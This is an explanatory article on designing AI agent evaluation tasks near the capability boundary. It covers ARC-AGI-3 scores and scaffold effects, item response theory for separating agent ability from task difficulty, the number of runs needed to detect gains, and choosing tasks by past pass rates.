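# Designing agent evaluation tasks near the capability boundary to detect progress

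## Agent tasks, pass rates and the capability boundary

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it use tools and act over many steps. It reads the state of a computer, website or game, picks an action, sees the result and picks again. Developers and independent evaluators test agents by giving them tasks and counting successes. A fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule is called a benchmark. People use benchmark scores to compare products, track progress and judge risk, so the scores need to change when the agents do. An agent that passes every task, or fails every one, can improve a good deal without its score changing. Improvement shows on tasks that the agent sometimes passes and sometimes fails. Much of the work of designing an agent evaluation is finding or building such tasks and interpreting the results correctly.

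### The parts of a task

One good example is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026 and described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each task is a small puzzle game with several levels. On every turn, the agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colors, and replies with a key, an undo, or a click on a cell. The game changes only when the agent acts. The instructions begin with "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and otherwise cover only the format of the reply, so the agent must work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. In the official test, the foundation gives the agent no tools. It also limits the number of actions, mainly to hold down the cost of testing. If the human baseline for a level is 10 actions, the agent is stopped after 50.

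The last part is the grader, which is the program, model or person that decides whether a run succeeded. In ARC-AGI-3, the game software detects when a level is completed, and a formula then turns completed levels into a score. If the human baseline is *h* actions and the agent took *a*, the level earns (*h*/*a*)², capped slightly above full marks for agents that beat the baseline. An agent that needs 20 actions where the human needed 10 earns 25%, and one that finishes at the limit of 50 earns 4%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level carries 1/15 of the weight and the fifth carries 5/15.

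Most agent tasks look more like office work. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, listed the usual parts of a task in an early call for ideas, since replaced: a virtual machine, a prompt, a rule about internet access, a scoring method, and a "submit" action the agent uses to declare that it has finished. One of its examples was a web application for playing an obscure variant of a board game.

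A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. METR warned contributors that runs with the same setup vary a fair amount even at temperature zero, the setting meant to make a model's choice of words as predictable as possible. Because one run is weak evidence of what an agent can do, evaluators use the pass rate, which is the share of runs on a task that the grader accepts, for one agent or for a stated group. A group's pass rate depends on who is in it. The ARC Prize Foundation had ten members of the public try each game and kept only games that at least two of them finished completely. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games is compatible with a pass rate of 20% among first-time players on some of them.

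A pass rate also differs from a score like ARC-AGI-3's. An agent that finished every level of every game, but took twice as many actions as a human on each level, would have a pass rate of 100% and a score of 25%.

The scaffold is the software around the model; many writers, including ARC Prize, call it a harness. It runs the tools, carries out retries, enforces step limits and decides what the model remembers from one step to the next. On ARC-AGI-3, how the scaffold handled memory made a difference of tens of points.

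### Four uses, four kinds of task

Evaluators put the same benchmark to quite different uses, and a set of tasks that serves one of them can be useless for another.

A task helps rank agents only if their results on it differ, so a game that all of them finish, or none, doesn't help. At ARC-AGI-3's launch, the four leading models scored 0.50%, 0.40%, 0.20% and 0.10% on the 55 games that the foundation holds back for testing commercial models. This ranking is fragile because finishing only the first level of one five-level game, at human efficiency, adds about 0.12 percentage points to the total score under the foundation's weights. Three or four easy opening levels would cover the gap between last place and first.

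An evaluator measuring a single agent doesn't know its ability beforehand, and so needs tasks that span a wide range of difficulty. METR asks for such a range in *Desiderata*, its published requirements for tasks, and adds that difficulty should be spread fairly evenly across it. If the tasks are clustered at easy and hard levels, an agent that improves steadily will seem to improve quickly, stall for a long time, then improve quickly again. Once the evaluator roughly knows the agent's level, further runs are best used on tasks close to it, for reasons that the formula for information makes precise.

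Detecting a change in an agent requires tasks slightly harder than those it passes reliably, run again under the same conditions. To keep this comparison from being misread, under METR's requirements tasks should have varied bottlenecks, and each should contain at most one large hard step. If web browsing blocks an agent on every task, one small repair to its browsing will look like a large gain in general ability. METR illustrates the second requirement with an agent that can do 95 of a task's 100 parts. It fails the whole task until it learns the other five, and then its score jumps.

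These preferences reverse when the goal is to show that an agent *cannot* yet do something. A pass rate near zero, which is worthless for detecting change, is then the result that supports the claim. How strongly it does so depends on how easy the failed tasks were. Failure at a simple component of the activity people fear is much better evidence than failure at something harder than the activity, because an agent that fails the harder task may still manage the activity itself. METR wants tasks where it is "comforting if an agent fails," and a set in which an agent that makes very little progress on any task is very unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk. The evaluator also has to give the agent every help, since a failure that better software would have prevented is not reassuring. A ranking only requires that conditions be the same for every agent.

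METR said its ideal task would take a human professional six to eight hours, while its earlier call had asked for some tasks above 20 hours. It has since paused the program that paid for submissions. Any fixed number of hours goes out of date as agents improve, but the requirement of an even spread still applies.

### A range of pass rates

The capability boundary of an agent is the range of tasks that it sometimes passes and sometimes fails under given conditions. Because runs vary, an agent's pass rate usually falls gradually as tasks get harder, so the boundary is not a sharp line between possible and impossible tasks. Evaluators have to pick cut-offs for it, such as pass rates of 10% and 90%, and the choice is a convention.

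The width of the capability boundary depends on the tasks. ARC Prize tested OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 games in September 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a "more binary-like pattern" in which a frontier model that has understood a game's mechanics generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected that even an AI able to solve the games would need far more actions than people do. Where success depends on a single insight, such as understanding a game's mechanics, the boundary may be narrow and tasks within it hard to find.

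An average pass rate over many tasks can hide which tasks are near an agent's capability boundary. Suppose an agent scores 50% on a benchmark of ten tasks. It may pass each task half the time, which would put all ten near its boundary. Or it may always pass five and never pass the other five, which would put none of them there. In the second case, the score will stay at 50% even if the agent improves a good deal, so evaluators who want to detect progress need each task's pass rate.

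### Whose boundary, and under what conditions

The 2026 ARC-AGI-3 results show how much a score can depend on the test conditions. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the held-back games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the trouble to the official scaffold. It discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to interpret the game again each turn, and it deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI's engineers kept the reasoning and had the model summarize old material, its score on the easier public demonstration games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output. For comparison, they estimated that the average human tester had scored 48%.

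OpenAI concluded that evaluations rarely measure a model in isolation and that comparisons should use the settings its customers use. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize answered that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons between companies fair. Both positions are reasonable because they suit different uses of a test, and by September ARC Prize was treating them that way. It now reports two results. The standard setup, used for comparing models, gives every model the same minimal interface, in which the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, is for finding out how well one model can do. It preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations.

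| Model | Month (2026) | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard scores for the last two models come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report on the foundation's end-of-year results. ARC Prize's running list, *Results*, confirms the 100% but gives one figure per model without naming the setup, which can easily mislead readers. The list shows OpenAI's models rising from 7.8% in July to nearly 100% in September, but on the standard setup they rose to 62.7%. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* made a similar complaint about OpenAI's launch publicity. The ranking of the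 leading models also differs between sources. Faisal puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard setup, with 81.2%, while ARC Prize's list puts it behind, with 97.7%.

So a capability boundary depends on the model, scaffold, budget and prompt together. Evaluators who refer to "the model's" boundary usually don't specify the other three.

The capability boundary also differs from one skill to the next. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, the preceding benchmark in the series, which uses static puzzles with worked examples. In the same month, it scored 7.8% on the interactive games. OpenAI's experiment showed that the scaffold caused some of that gap, but even with the better scaffold the model scored only 38.3% on the easier public games. Results also vary within a single benchmark. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that, before the launch, the foundation hired researchers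 to build scaffolds around three of the public games and then tested those scaffolds on other games. With one of them, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another game. The average of these two results, about 49%, does not reflect the model's performance on either game.

### Three hard cases

With cut-offs at 10% and 90%, a task that an agent has passed once in 100 runs lies beyond the capability boundary, but an evaluator should first check how likely that pass would be by luck alone. The ARC Prize Foundation calculated that a player choosing moves at random clears the opening level of one public game once in 355 tries. At that rate, 100 random runs would include at least one pass about 25% of the time, so a single pass means very little. For later levels, the foundation required that random play succeed no more than once in 10,000 tries. Luck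 would then produce a pass in 100 runs at most 1% of the time, so a single pass is real but thin evidence of ability. A related rule of thumb applies to whole benchmarks. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), which introduced the benchmark of that name, advises against reading anything into scores below 5%, because they probably reflect noise or incidental pattern matches.

Whether a true pass rate of 1% matters depends on the use. An evaluator who runs such a task ten times has about a 90% chance of seeing no successes and recording a failure. But someone who can try 100 times and recognize a success has a 63% chance of getting one. One pass in 100 therefore counts against a claim that an agent cannot do something dangerous, even if the task is labeled "beyond the boundary".

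When an agent passes a task only with a hint, the versions with and without the hint are best treated as separate tasks, since the first may be well inside the capability boundary while the second is still beyond it. METR makes easier versions of hard tasks by adding guidance or supplying part of the solution. Comparing results on the two versions is more informative than either result alone, because the hint points to what the agent was missing. The custom scaffold that raised Opus 4.6's score to 97.1% was in effect a hint, because it supplied a strategy that people had worked out in advance. The foundation inferred from its success that the model could already read the grid, so perception was not what had limited it. Evaluators can also give hints without realizing it, through a long prompt or a scaffold tuned on similar tasks, and then credit the agent with work that a person did.

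In the third case, where the agent passes a task only on ten times the budget, the boundary does move, and the evaluator has to say which budget the claim refers to. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported the best-known example. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on 100 held-back puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, the first benchmark in the series, and 87.5% with 172 times the computation. Roughly a dozen puzzles were therefore within reach only on the larger budget. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that scores tend to level off as thinking time grows.

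The capability boundary can fall in a different place depending on whether the budget limits dollars, moves or thinking per move. On the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at the maximum, yet the test at maximum effort cost less, at about $26,000 against $38,000. With the adapted setup, effort hardly mattered, and every setting scored at least 96.7%. ARC Prize's leaderboard has a rule of showing only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, and all twelve of its published tests of Astra cost more.

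### Which task moves

Results from OpenAI's two autumn models suggest that tasks near the capability boundary are better at detecting progress. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, the score on the standard setup rose from 62.7% to 70.3%. The score on the adapted setup rose only from 99.9% to 100% because it was saturated, meaning it had almost no room to rise. Only the standard setup had room to show a clear improvement, though with just 55 games, some of the 7.6-point gain may be chance.

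An improvement also changes the pass rate on a single task more when the agent already passes about half the time than when it almost always fails. Suppose a modest improvement doubles an agent's odds of success (the ratio of passes to failures) on every task. Odds of 1 to 1 become 2 to 1, which raises the pass rate from 50% to 67%. Odds of 1 to 99 become 2 to 99, which raises it only from 1% to about 2%.

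| Task | Pass rate before | Pass rate after | Expected passes in 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far too hard | 1% | 2% | 0.2, then 0.4 |
| Within the boundary | 50% | 67% | 10, then 13.3 |
| Mastered | 99% | 99.5% | 19.8, then 19.9 |

Real improvements are less uniform than this. If an agent fails the hardest of the three tasks because of one missing step, learning that step could raise its pass rate from 1% to 90% in a single release. This is a reason to keep a few such tasks in the set, even though most updates won't change their pass rates.

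## Item response theory: putting tasks and agents on one scale

A pass rate depends on both the agent's ability and the difficulty of the tasks, so an agent that passes 40% of one benchmark may be stronger than an agent that passes 60% of another. Item response theory, the statistics behind standardized tests such as the SAT, separates ability from difficulty. It gives each test taker (here, an agent) an ability and each question (here, a task) a difficulty on the same scale, and the difference between them determines the chance of success.

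### Two models of a pass

The simplest version is the Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

When an agent's ability equals a task's difficulty, it has a 50% chance of passing. An agent one unit above the difficulty passes 73% of the time, two units above 88%, and three units above 95%. An agent one, two or three units below passes 27%, 12% or 5% of the time, respectively. Each unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7, so doubling an agent's odds on every task corresponds to a gain of about 0.7 units.

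In the Rasch model, an agent's odds of success on a task depend only on the difference between the agent's ability and the task's difficulty. If one agent's odds are three times another's on an easy task, they are also three times as high on a hard one. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter, explains that this property lets evaluators compare agents that took different tasks, as long as the model fits the results.

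The two-parameter model adds a discrimination, *a*, for each task:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a* × (ability − difficulty)))

Discrimination, *a*, is how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability. With *a* = 3, an agent one unit above the task's difficulty passes 95% of the time and an agent one unit below passes 5%. With *a* = 0.3, the same two agents pass 57% and 43% of the time, so the task barely separates them. Setting *a* to 1 for every task gives the Rasch model.

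Real tasks differ in discrimination. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted the Rasch and two-parameter models to the answers of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. Discrimination varied about tenfold within every benchmark, and statistical tests rejected the Rasch model's assumption of equal slopes on all eight. But the choice of model may hardly matter for ranking agents. In *Model or Scaffold?*, Bulut (2026) compared the two on 166 submissions to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. The two-parameter model fitted better, but its ability estimates correlated at 0.995 with the Rasch estimates. The choice matters more for selecting tasks, because one sharply discriminating task can measure ability as precisely as several ordinary ones.

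### Fitting the scale to a table of results

Fitting starts from a table with a row for each agent, a column for each task, and a pass or fail in each cell. The software makes rough guesses for all the abilities and difficulties, computes how probable the table would be if those guesses were right, and adjusts them to make the table more probable. If an agent passed more tasks than expected from its current ability estimate, the estimate goes up. If strong agents failed a task currently rated easy, the task's difficulty goes up. The software stops when no adjustment makes the table more probable. In the two-parameter model, a task gets a high discrimination if nearly all the agents that passed it are stronger than those that failed it, and passing such a task counts for more in an agent's ability estimate.

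The scale has no natural zero, since adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all predictions unchanged. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) fitted the Rasch model to agents' results and set the average ability to zero, a common convention. An ability of 1.2 therefore means nothing on its own, and abilities from two separate fits are comparable only if something, such as a shared set of tasks, links the scales.

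Small tables easily produce extreme estimates. Many researchers limit this by adding priors, assumptions that pull estimates toward ordinary values. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) does so for coding agents. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured how much priors help. They split their language models into two halves, fitted each half separately, picked the 25 questions that discriminated most in one half, and checked them in the other. The questions from one benchmark kept 28% of their apparent discrimination without priors and 68% with them.

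### The information in one run

Information is how much one run on a task narrows the estimate of an agent's ability. It depends on how fast the pass rate *p* changes with ability and on how noisy a single result is. In the two-parameter model, the pass rate rises with ability at a rate of *a* × *p*(1 − *p*). A single pass or fail has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). Information is the square of the first divided by the second:

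information = [*a* × *p*(1 − *p*)]² / [*p*(1 − *p*)] = *a*² × *p*(1 − *p*)

With *a* = 1, this peaks at 0.25 when the agent passes half the time. It falls to half the peak at pass rates of about 15% and 85%, where the task's difficulty is 1.8 units above or below the agent's ability. At a pass rate of 1% it is about 0.01, so an evaluator needs about 25 runs on such a task to learn as much as from one run on a task the agent passes half the time.

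Doubling a task's discrimination quadruples its peak information but halves the range of abilities over which the task is useful. With *a* = 2, information falls to half its peak when an agent's ability is 0.9 units from the task's difficulty. Games that depend on a single insight, like some of those in ARC-AGI-3, probably have high discrimination, so they measure ability well near their difficulty but provide little information elsewhere.

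When runs are independent, their information adds up, and the standard error of the estimated ability is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. The table shows this for *a* = 1.

| Pass rate on each of 100 runs | Total information | Standard error of ability |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 0.20 |
| 15% or 85% | 12.8 | 0.28 |
| 5% or 95% | 4.8 | 0.46 |
| 1% or 99% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With a standard error of 0.20, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.4 units on either side of the ability estimate. In Bulut's Rasch analysis of SWE-bench Verified, the median standard error was 0.14, which corresponds to a total information of about 51. Roughly 200 tasks with difficulty equal to the agent's ability would have given the same precision as the benchmark's 500. Bulut also simulated short tests that always picked the unused task whose difficulty was closest to the current estimate of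 the agent's ability. The average error in predicting an agent's full score was 3.2 percentage points with 25 tasks chosen this way, compared with 4.8 for 25 random tasks.

### Where to place a task to detect a gain

A task measures a single agent best when its difficulty equals the agent's ability. To detect the difference between an old version of an agent with ability θ and a new one with ability θ + *d*, the best difficulty is halfway between the two, at θ + *d*/2. Making a task harder lowers each version's pass rate *p* at a rate of *p*(1 − *p*), and the gap between the pass rates is widest when these two rates are equal. This happens when the new version's pass rate is as far above 50% as the old version's is below it.

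A standard formula gives the number of runs that each version needs:

runs per version = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the old and new pass rates. The constant 7.85 applies when the evaluator accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real change.

| Task difficulty above old ability | Pass rates, gain of 1 | Runs per version | Pass rates, gain of 3 | Runs per version |
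|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% → 73% | 66 | 50% → 95% | 11 |
| 0.5 | 38% → 62% | 61 | 38% → 92% | 8 |
| 1.5 | 18% → 38% | 79 | 18% → 82% | 6 |
| 4 | 2% → 5% | 570 | 2% → 27% | 27 |

For a gain of 1, the best task is half a unit above the old ability and needs about 61 runs per version. Small errors in placement matter little, since a task exactly at the old ability needs only 66, but a task four units above it needs about 570. For a gain of 3, the old version passes the best task only 18% of the time. The formula gives about 6 runs per version for that task, though it is rough for numbers that small. The task four units above the old ability would need about 27.

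How far a task should exceed an agent's current ability therefore depends on how big a gain the evaluator expects. The common rule of keeping tasks with pass rates between 30% and 70% suits gains of up to about 1.7 units, but gains between recent releases have varied much more widely. If we crudely treat ARC-AGI-3's standard score as the pass rate on one typical task, GPT-6 Astra gained about 3 units over GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-6.2 Astra gained about a third of a unit over GPT-6 Astra. The best task for detecting the first gain would have been one the older model passed 18% of the time, and the best task for the second would have been one it passed 46% of the time. Even with the best task, detecting the second gain would have taken over 500 runs per version. An evaluator who can't guess the size of the next gain can use tasks whose difficulty ranges from the agent's current ability to half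 the largest plausible gain above it.

Dividing the runs among several tasks of similar difficulty is usually better than repeating one task 61 times, because a change on one task may not extend to others.

### A fitted scale: CWE-bench

CWE-bench is a benchmark of 250 security tasks. Each task gives the agent a real open-source repository in which the benchmark's builders planted vulnerabilities. The agent must find and repair them without knowing what or where they are. A run passes if the repair blocks the builders' attacks and the software still works. In *CWE-bench*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) ran eleven agents four times on every task and fitted the Rasch model to the 11,000 results.

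The fitted model placed 66 of the 250 tasks above the ability of the strongest agent, Claude Opus 5.5, so it predicts that this agent will pass each of them less than half the time. When the researchers refitted the model to resampled data, the number of such tasks ranged from 48 to 78. On the task of median difficulty, the predicted pass rate was 77% for the top four agents, 61% for the middle two and 42% for the other five. The top group is therefore about 1.5 units above the bottom group on the ability scale.

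A scale like this helps to distinguish between tasks that one agent always failed. Claude Opus 5.5 failed all four runs on 52 tasks. But an agent with a 30% chance of passing a task will fail it four times in a row about 24% of the time, so some of those 52 may be well within its capability boundary. The other agents' 40 runs on each task help to identify which ones, because a task that weaker agents sometimes pass is probably not far beyond the strongest agent.

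A Wright map is a chart that plots agents and tasks along one line. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) recommends these charts because they show whether the tasks cover the agents' whole range of ability or cluster in one part of it. On CWE-bench, an evaluator waiting for a slightly better Claude Opus would concentrate on the tasks just above the current version's position on the map and save the hardest of the 66 tasks for a larger improvement.

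### One ability or several

Both models assume that a single number describes an agent's ability, and several studies of language models support this as an approximation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyzed the scores of 156 language models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) built a scale on the same assumption and found that one number per model predicted benchmark scores well. It also cites an analysis of nearly the same data that found a second pattern, common in Claude models, of strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics.

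Other results fit the assumption less well. On safety benchmarks, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one factor explained only 47% of the differences. They needed three: strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and handling of harm that depends on context. Language models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless ones that looked harmful, so no single "safety ability" could describe both. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found one dominant factor across five benchmarks, but almost no correlation (0.04) between a coding test and a test of hard general knowledge. Some of its correlations may rest on as few as five models, so the 0.04 figure is weak evidence.

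Studies that compare very different models may also exaggerate how well a single number describes an agent's ability. Models ranging from small, old ones to the latest differ mostly in overall strength, while two successive versions of one agent are much closer and may differ mainly in one skill. On CWE-bench, the four leading agents are within three percentage points of each other on average, but each of them did best on at least one of the ten classes of weakness, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra did best on three each. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 33 tasks that GPT-6 Astra never passed, and GPT-6 Astra passed 17 that Claude Opus 5.5 never passed. With four runs per task, chance explains some of these differences, but probably not all.

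Multidimensional models give each agent several abilities. The important choice is whether strength in one can make up for weakness in another. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) uses the example of recognizing a person, where skill at recognizing voices can make up for a poor view of the face. If abilities compensate fully, an agent two units above a task's requirement in one skill and two units below it in another passes half the time. In many agent tasks, abilities don't compensate like this because every step has to succeed. If an agent finds the right web page 10% of the time and then processes it correctly 90% of the time, it passes 9% of runs. Perfect processing would raise the pass rate only to 10%, while always finding the right page would raise it to 90%. An evaluator looking for progress in one skill therefore needs tasks where that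 skill limits the pass rate.

The Rasch and two-parameter models also leave out differences in consistency between agents. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 have similar average pass rates on CWE-bench, 64% and 67%. But Claude Opus 5.5 had mixed results on 66 tasks and GPT-6 Astra on 44, which suggests GPT-6 Astra's capability boundary is narrower. The Rasch model gives both agents curves of the same shape. Adding a discrimination parameter wouldn't fix this, because discrimination varies by task, not by agent.

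### Results that are not independent

The formula for the standard error assumes local independence, which means that once ability and difficulty are known, one result gives no further information about another. Agent tasks often violate this assumption. Ten tasks in the same code repository may all fail because the agent can't install one package, and a slow server can spoil a whole afternoon's runs. If 100 runs at a 50% pass rate are really 20 groups of five that always pass or fail together, there are only 20 independent results, and the standard error is 0.45 rather than 0.20.

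The same agent's estimated ability can also vary from one test to the next. Bulut used earlier submissions to predict the ability of new ones with the same language model and scaffold, and the 95% intervals contained the new result only 58% of the time. Bulut attributes this to ordinary variation between runs and to differences that the labels don't show, such as a newer version of the scaffold or a larger number of attempts. An evaluator who compares two releases using only the standard error of 0.14 will therefore sometimes mistake a change in the scaffold for a better model.

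### Few agents, and tasks that nobody passes

Exam boards can fit item response models to results from thousands of students, and evaluators can sometimes do the same with language models on simple question sets. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) used results from more than 4,000 language models for each of six such sets. A family of models not included in the fit scored lower on each successively harder group of questions, which supports the fitted difficulties, but those difficulties matched human ratings poorly. Agent runs are too expensive for samples this large, and CWE-bench's eleven agents are more typical.

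In experiments on synthetic data, *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) found that adding questions improved estimates of ability, but estimates of difficulty and discrimination improved mainly with more language models. On CWE-bench, each task has 44 runs, so the information formula gives a standard error of at least 0.3 units for its difficulty. Repeating the runs with the same agents would reduce this error, but it wouldn't show whether a different group of agents would find the same tasks hard.

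Researchers disagree about how many agents are needed. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, simulated 18,000 conditions based on six benchmarks. The fitting methods that scale to large benchmarks gave unreliable rankings and task estimates when there were few models or their abilities were unevenly distributed. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) reports a more hopeful result. It estimated difficulties from 12 language models, then refitted them leaving out one model at a time, and found average correlations of at least 0.97 with the original estimates. This is a fairly easy test, however, because each refit uses 11 of the original 12 models, and any weakness common to all 12 would affect every fit.

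Agents often share weaknesses because many of them use the same or closely related language models. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) examined 1,000 entries on a public leaderboard and found only 869 distinct models, which came from 50 combinations of model family and size. According to the paper, this duplication is harmless for estimating difficulty at that scale but misleading for anything that counts models. With eleven agents, even two near-copies could noticeably shift the scale toward whatever they both find hard.

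Tasks that nobody passes have no finite difficulty estimate. A higher difficulty always makes the failures more probable, so the estimate rises without limit. For tasks that everyone always passes, it falls without limit. On CWE-bench, 20 tasks went unsolved by all eleven agents, and on SWE-bench Verified, 27 went unsolved by all 166 submissions. Evaluators either drop such tasks, as Bulut did when fitting the two-parameter model, or use a prior that gives them a finite difficulty, in which case the prior largely determines the exact number.

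The results can still set a lower limit on a task's difficulty. Four failures by one agent are weak evidence, since they are compatible with a pass rate of up to about 53%. Forty-four failures by eleven agents are much stronger evidence. If the Rasch model holds, a rough calculation from the pass rates of CWE-bench's three groups puts the leading agents' pass rate on such a task below about 12%. This shows that the task is hard, but not whether the next version of an agent will pass it or whether success is years away.

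A high fitted difficulty doesn't show why agents fail. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* warns that it may also reflect whether the task is feasible, how strict the grader is and how familiar the material is. CWE-bench counts a run as a failure if the model provider's safety filter refuses the request, so refusals can make a task look difficult.

### The theory behind the number

A more basic criticism concerns the meaning of "ability". In *Position*, a paper that first appeared in September 2025, Jo and Wilson (2026) argue that a test score is evidence of capability only under a theory of how capability produces scores, and that AI evaluators rarely state theirs. Evaluators who report an average assume that all questions are equally informative. Those who use item response theory, even if only for its efficiency, assume instead that a hidden quantity generates the passes and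 failures.

Capability could instead be a checklist of skills that an agent either has or lacks. The agent then passes a task if it has the skills the task needs, apart from occasional slips and lucky guesses. Capability could also be a network in which some skills depend on others. Jo and Wilson tried four theories on seven open-source language models and eight kinds of question. Averages and item response theory mostly produced the same rankings. The two skill-based theories differed more on social reasoning. When Jo and Wilson added world knowledge as a separate skill, the estimates of social reasoning rose markedly even though the answers were the same, because the statistical model could now attribute some of the failures to missing knowledge.

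Their strongest point for agent evaluation is that all these theories come from the study of people and treat mistakes as random noise, whereas language models make systematic mistakes that depend on the wording of a question, the settings and the surrounding context. A benchmark usually has one wording per question, often from the same few writers, so these effects don't average out. In an extreme case, OpenAI's experiment with ARC-AGI-3, two scaffold settings nearly tripled a score.

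Jo and Wilson ask evaluators to state what a higher score means, what they held fixed, and whether their conclusions hold under another plausible theory. They don't want evaluators to abandon item response theory.

Defenders' best reply is that evaluators can test the theory on AI agents. A person who has seen an exam question can't answer it afresh, so examiners observe only one result per person on each question and have to make assumptions about that person's chance of answering correctly. An agent can start the same task from scratch a hundred times, which gives a direct estimate of its pass rate. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's chapter, a common scale requires that agents rank in the same order on every task and that the gaps between them be consistent. Suppose one agent passes a task 62% of the time and another passes it 38% of the time. On a harder task that the first passes 27% of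 the time, the Rasch model predicts a pass rate of about 12% for the second. A rate of 20% would suggest that the gaps are inconsistent, and 40% would reverse the ranking.

This test needs many runs. With four runs per task, as in CWE-bench, the standard error of a 50% pass rate is 25 percentage points, far too large to tell 12% from 20%. A hundred runs reduce it to 5 points, which is still marginal. Passing the test also doesn't show that the scale measures the intended ability. As the Stanford chapter notes, a set of coding tasks could form a perfectly consistent scale of how much each model has memorized.

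If a test fails because the gaps between agents differ across tasks, the ranking still holds as long as the agents keep the same order on every task. The evaluator has to give up only the claim that a gain of one unit means the same thing everywhere on the scale. The failure also applies only to the tasks and agents tested, and a narrower set of tasks may still pass.

Successful predictions also give item response theory modest support. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, Bulut predicted the scores of held-out submissions to within 4.1 percentage points when both the language model and the scaffold had appeared in other submissions. The support is only modest because simply averaging the scores of other submissions with the same language model was almost as accurate, at 4.9 points.

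Systematic errors are less of a problem when detecting progress than when measuring capability in general. If a badly worded prompt lowers the estimated ability of an agent's old and new versions by the same amount, the error cancels out when the evaluator compares them. But if the new version handles that prompt better, the evaluator will record a gain in ability that may disappear when someone rewrites the prompt. Evaluators can check this directly by running both versions on several wordings of the same task.

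## Choosing tasks by how often agents have passed them

Evaluators who have earlier agents' results can find useful tasks without fitting an item response model. The simplest rule is to keep only the tasks that 30% to 70% of those agents passed. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) proposed this rule to reduce the cost of testing. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public project that compares agents on nine benchmarks, spent about $40,000 on testing, even though it ran each agent only once and used at most two scaffolds per benchmark.

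### The 30–70% rule

According to the information formula, a run on a task that an agent passes 30% or 70% of the time gives 84% as much information as a run on a task it passes half the time. Ndzomga chose the 30–70% band before looking at any results, aiming to drop about half the tasks.

The study covered eight agent benchmarks, 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. Ndzomga hid some agents, chose tasks using only the other agents' results, and checked whether the chosen tasks put the agents in the same order as the full benchmark. There were five versions of this test, meant to move step by step further from the data used for selection:

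1. Hide one agent at a time, among agents that share a scaffold.
2. Hide one agent at a time, among all agents.
3. Hide a random fifth of the agents.
4. Hide every agent that uses a particular scaffold.
5. Follow the calendar, and predict each new agent from those submitted earlier.

The measure was the rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. Every selection rule had to pick the same number of tasks.

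| Tasks selected | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Passed by 30–70% of agents | 0.91 |
| Easiest | 0.89 |
| Even spread of difficulty | 0.88 |
| Greedy (repeatedly add the task that best improves predictions of past scores) | 0.84 |
| Random | 0.82 |
| Hardest | 0.64 |

The middle band had 44% to 70% fewer tasks than the full benchmarks. The easiest tasks did almost as well because they were often in the middle band too. On a benchmark where agents fail most tasks, the easiest ones are those that about half the agents pass. On USACO, a set of programming contest problems, the two selections shared only 14% of their tasks, and the middle band did better (0.94 against 0.86 for the easiest tasks).

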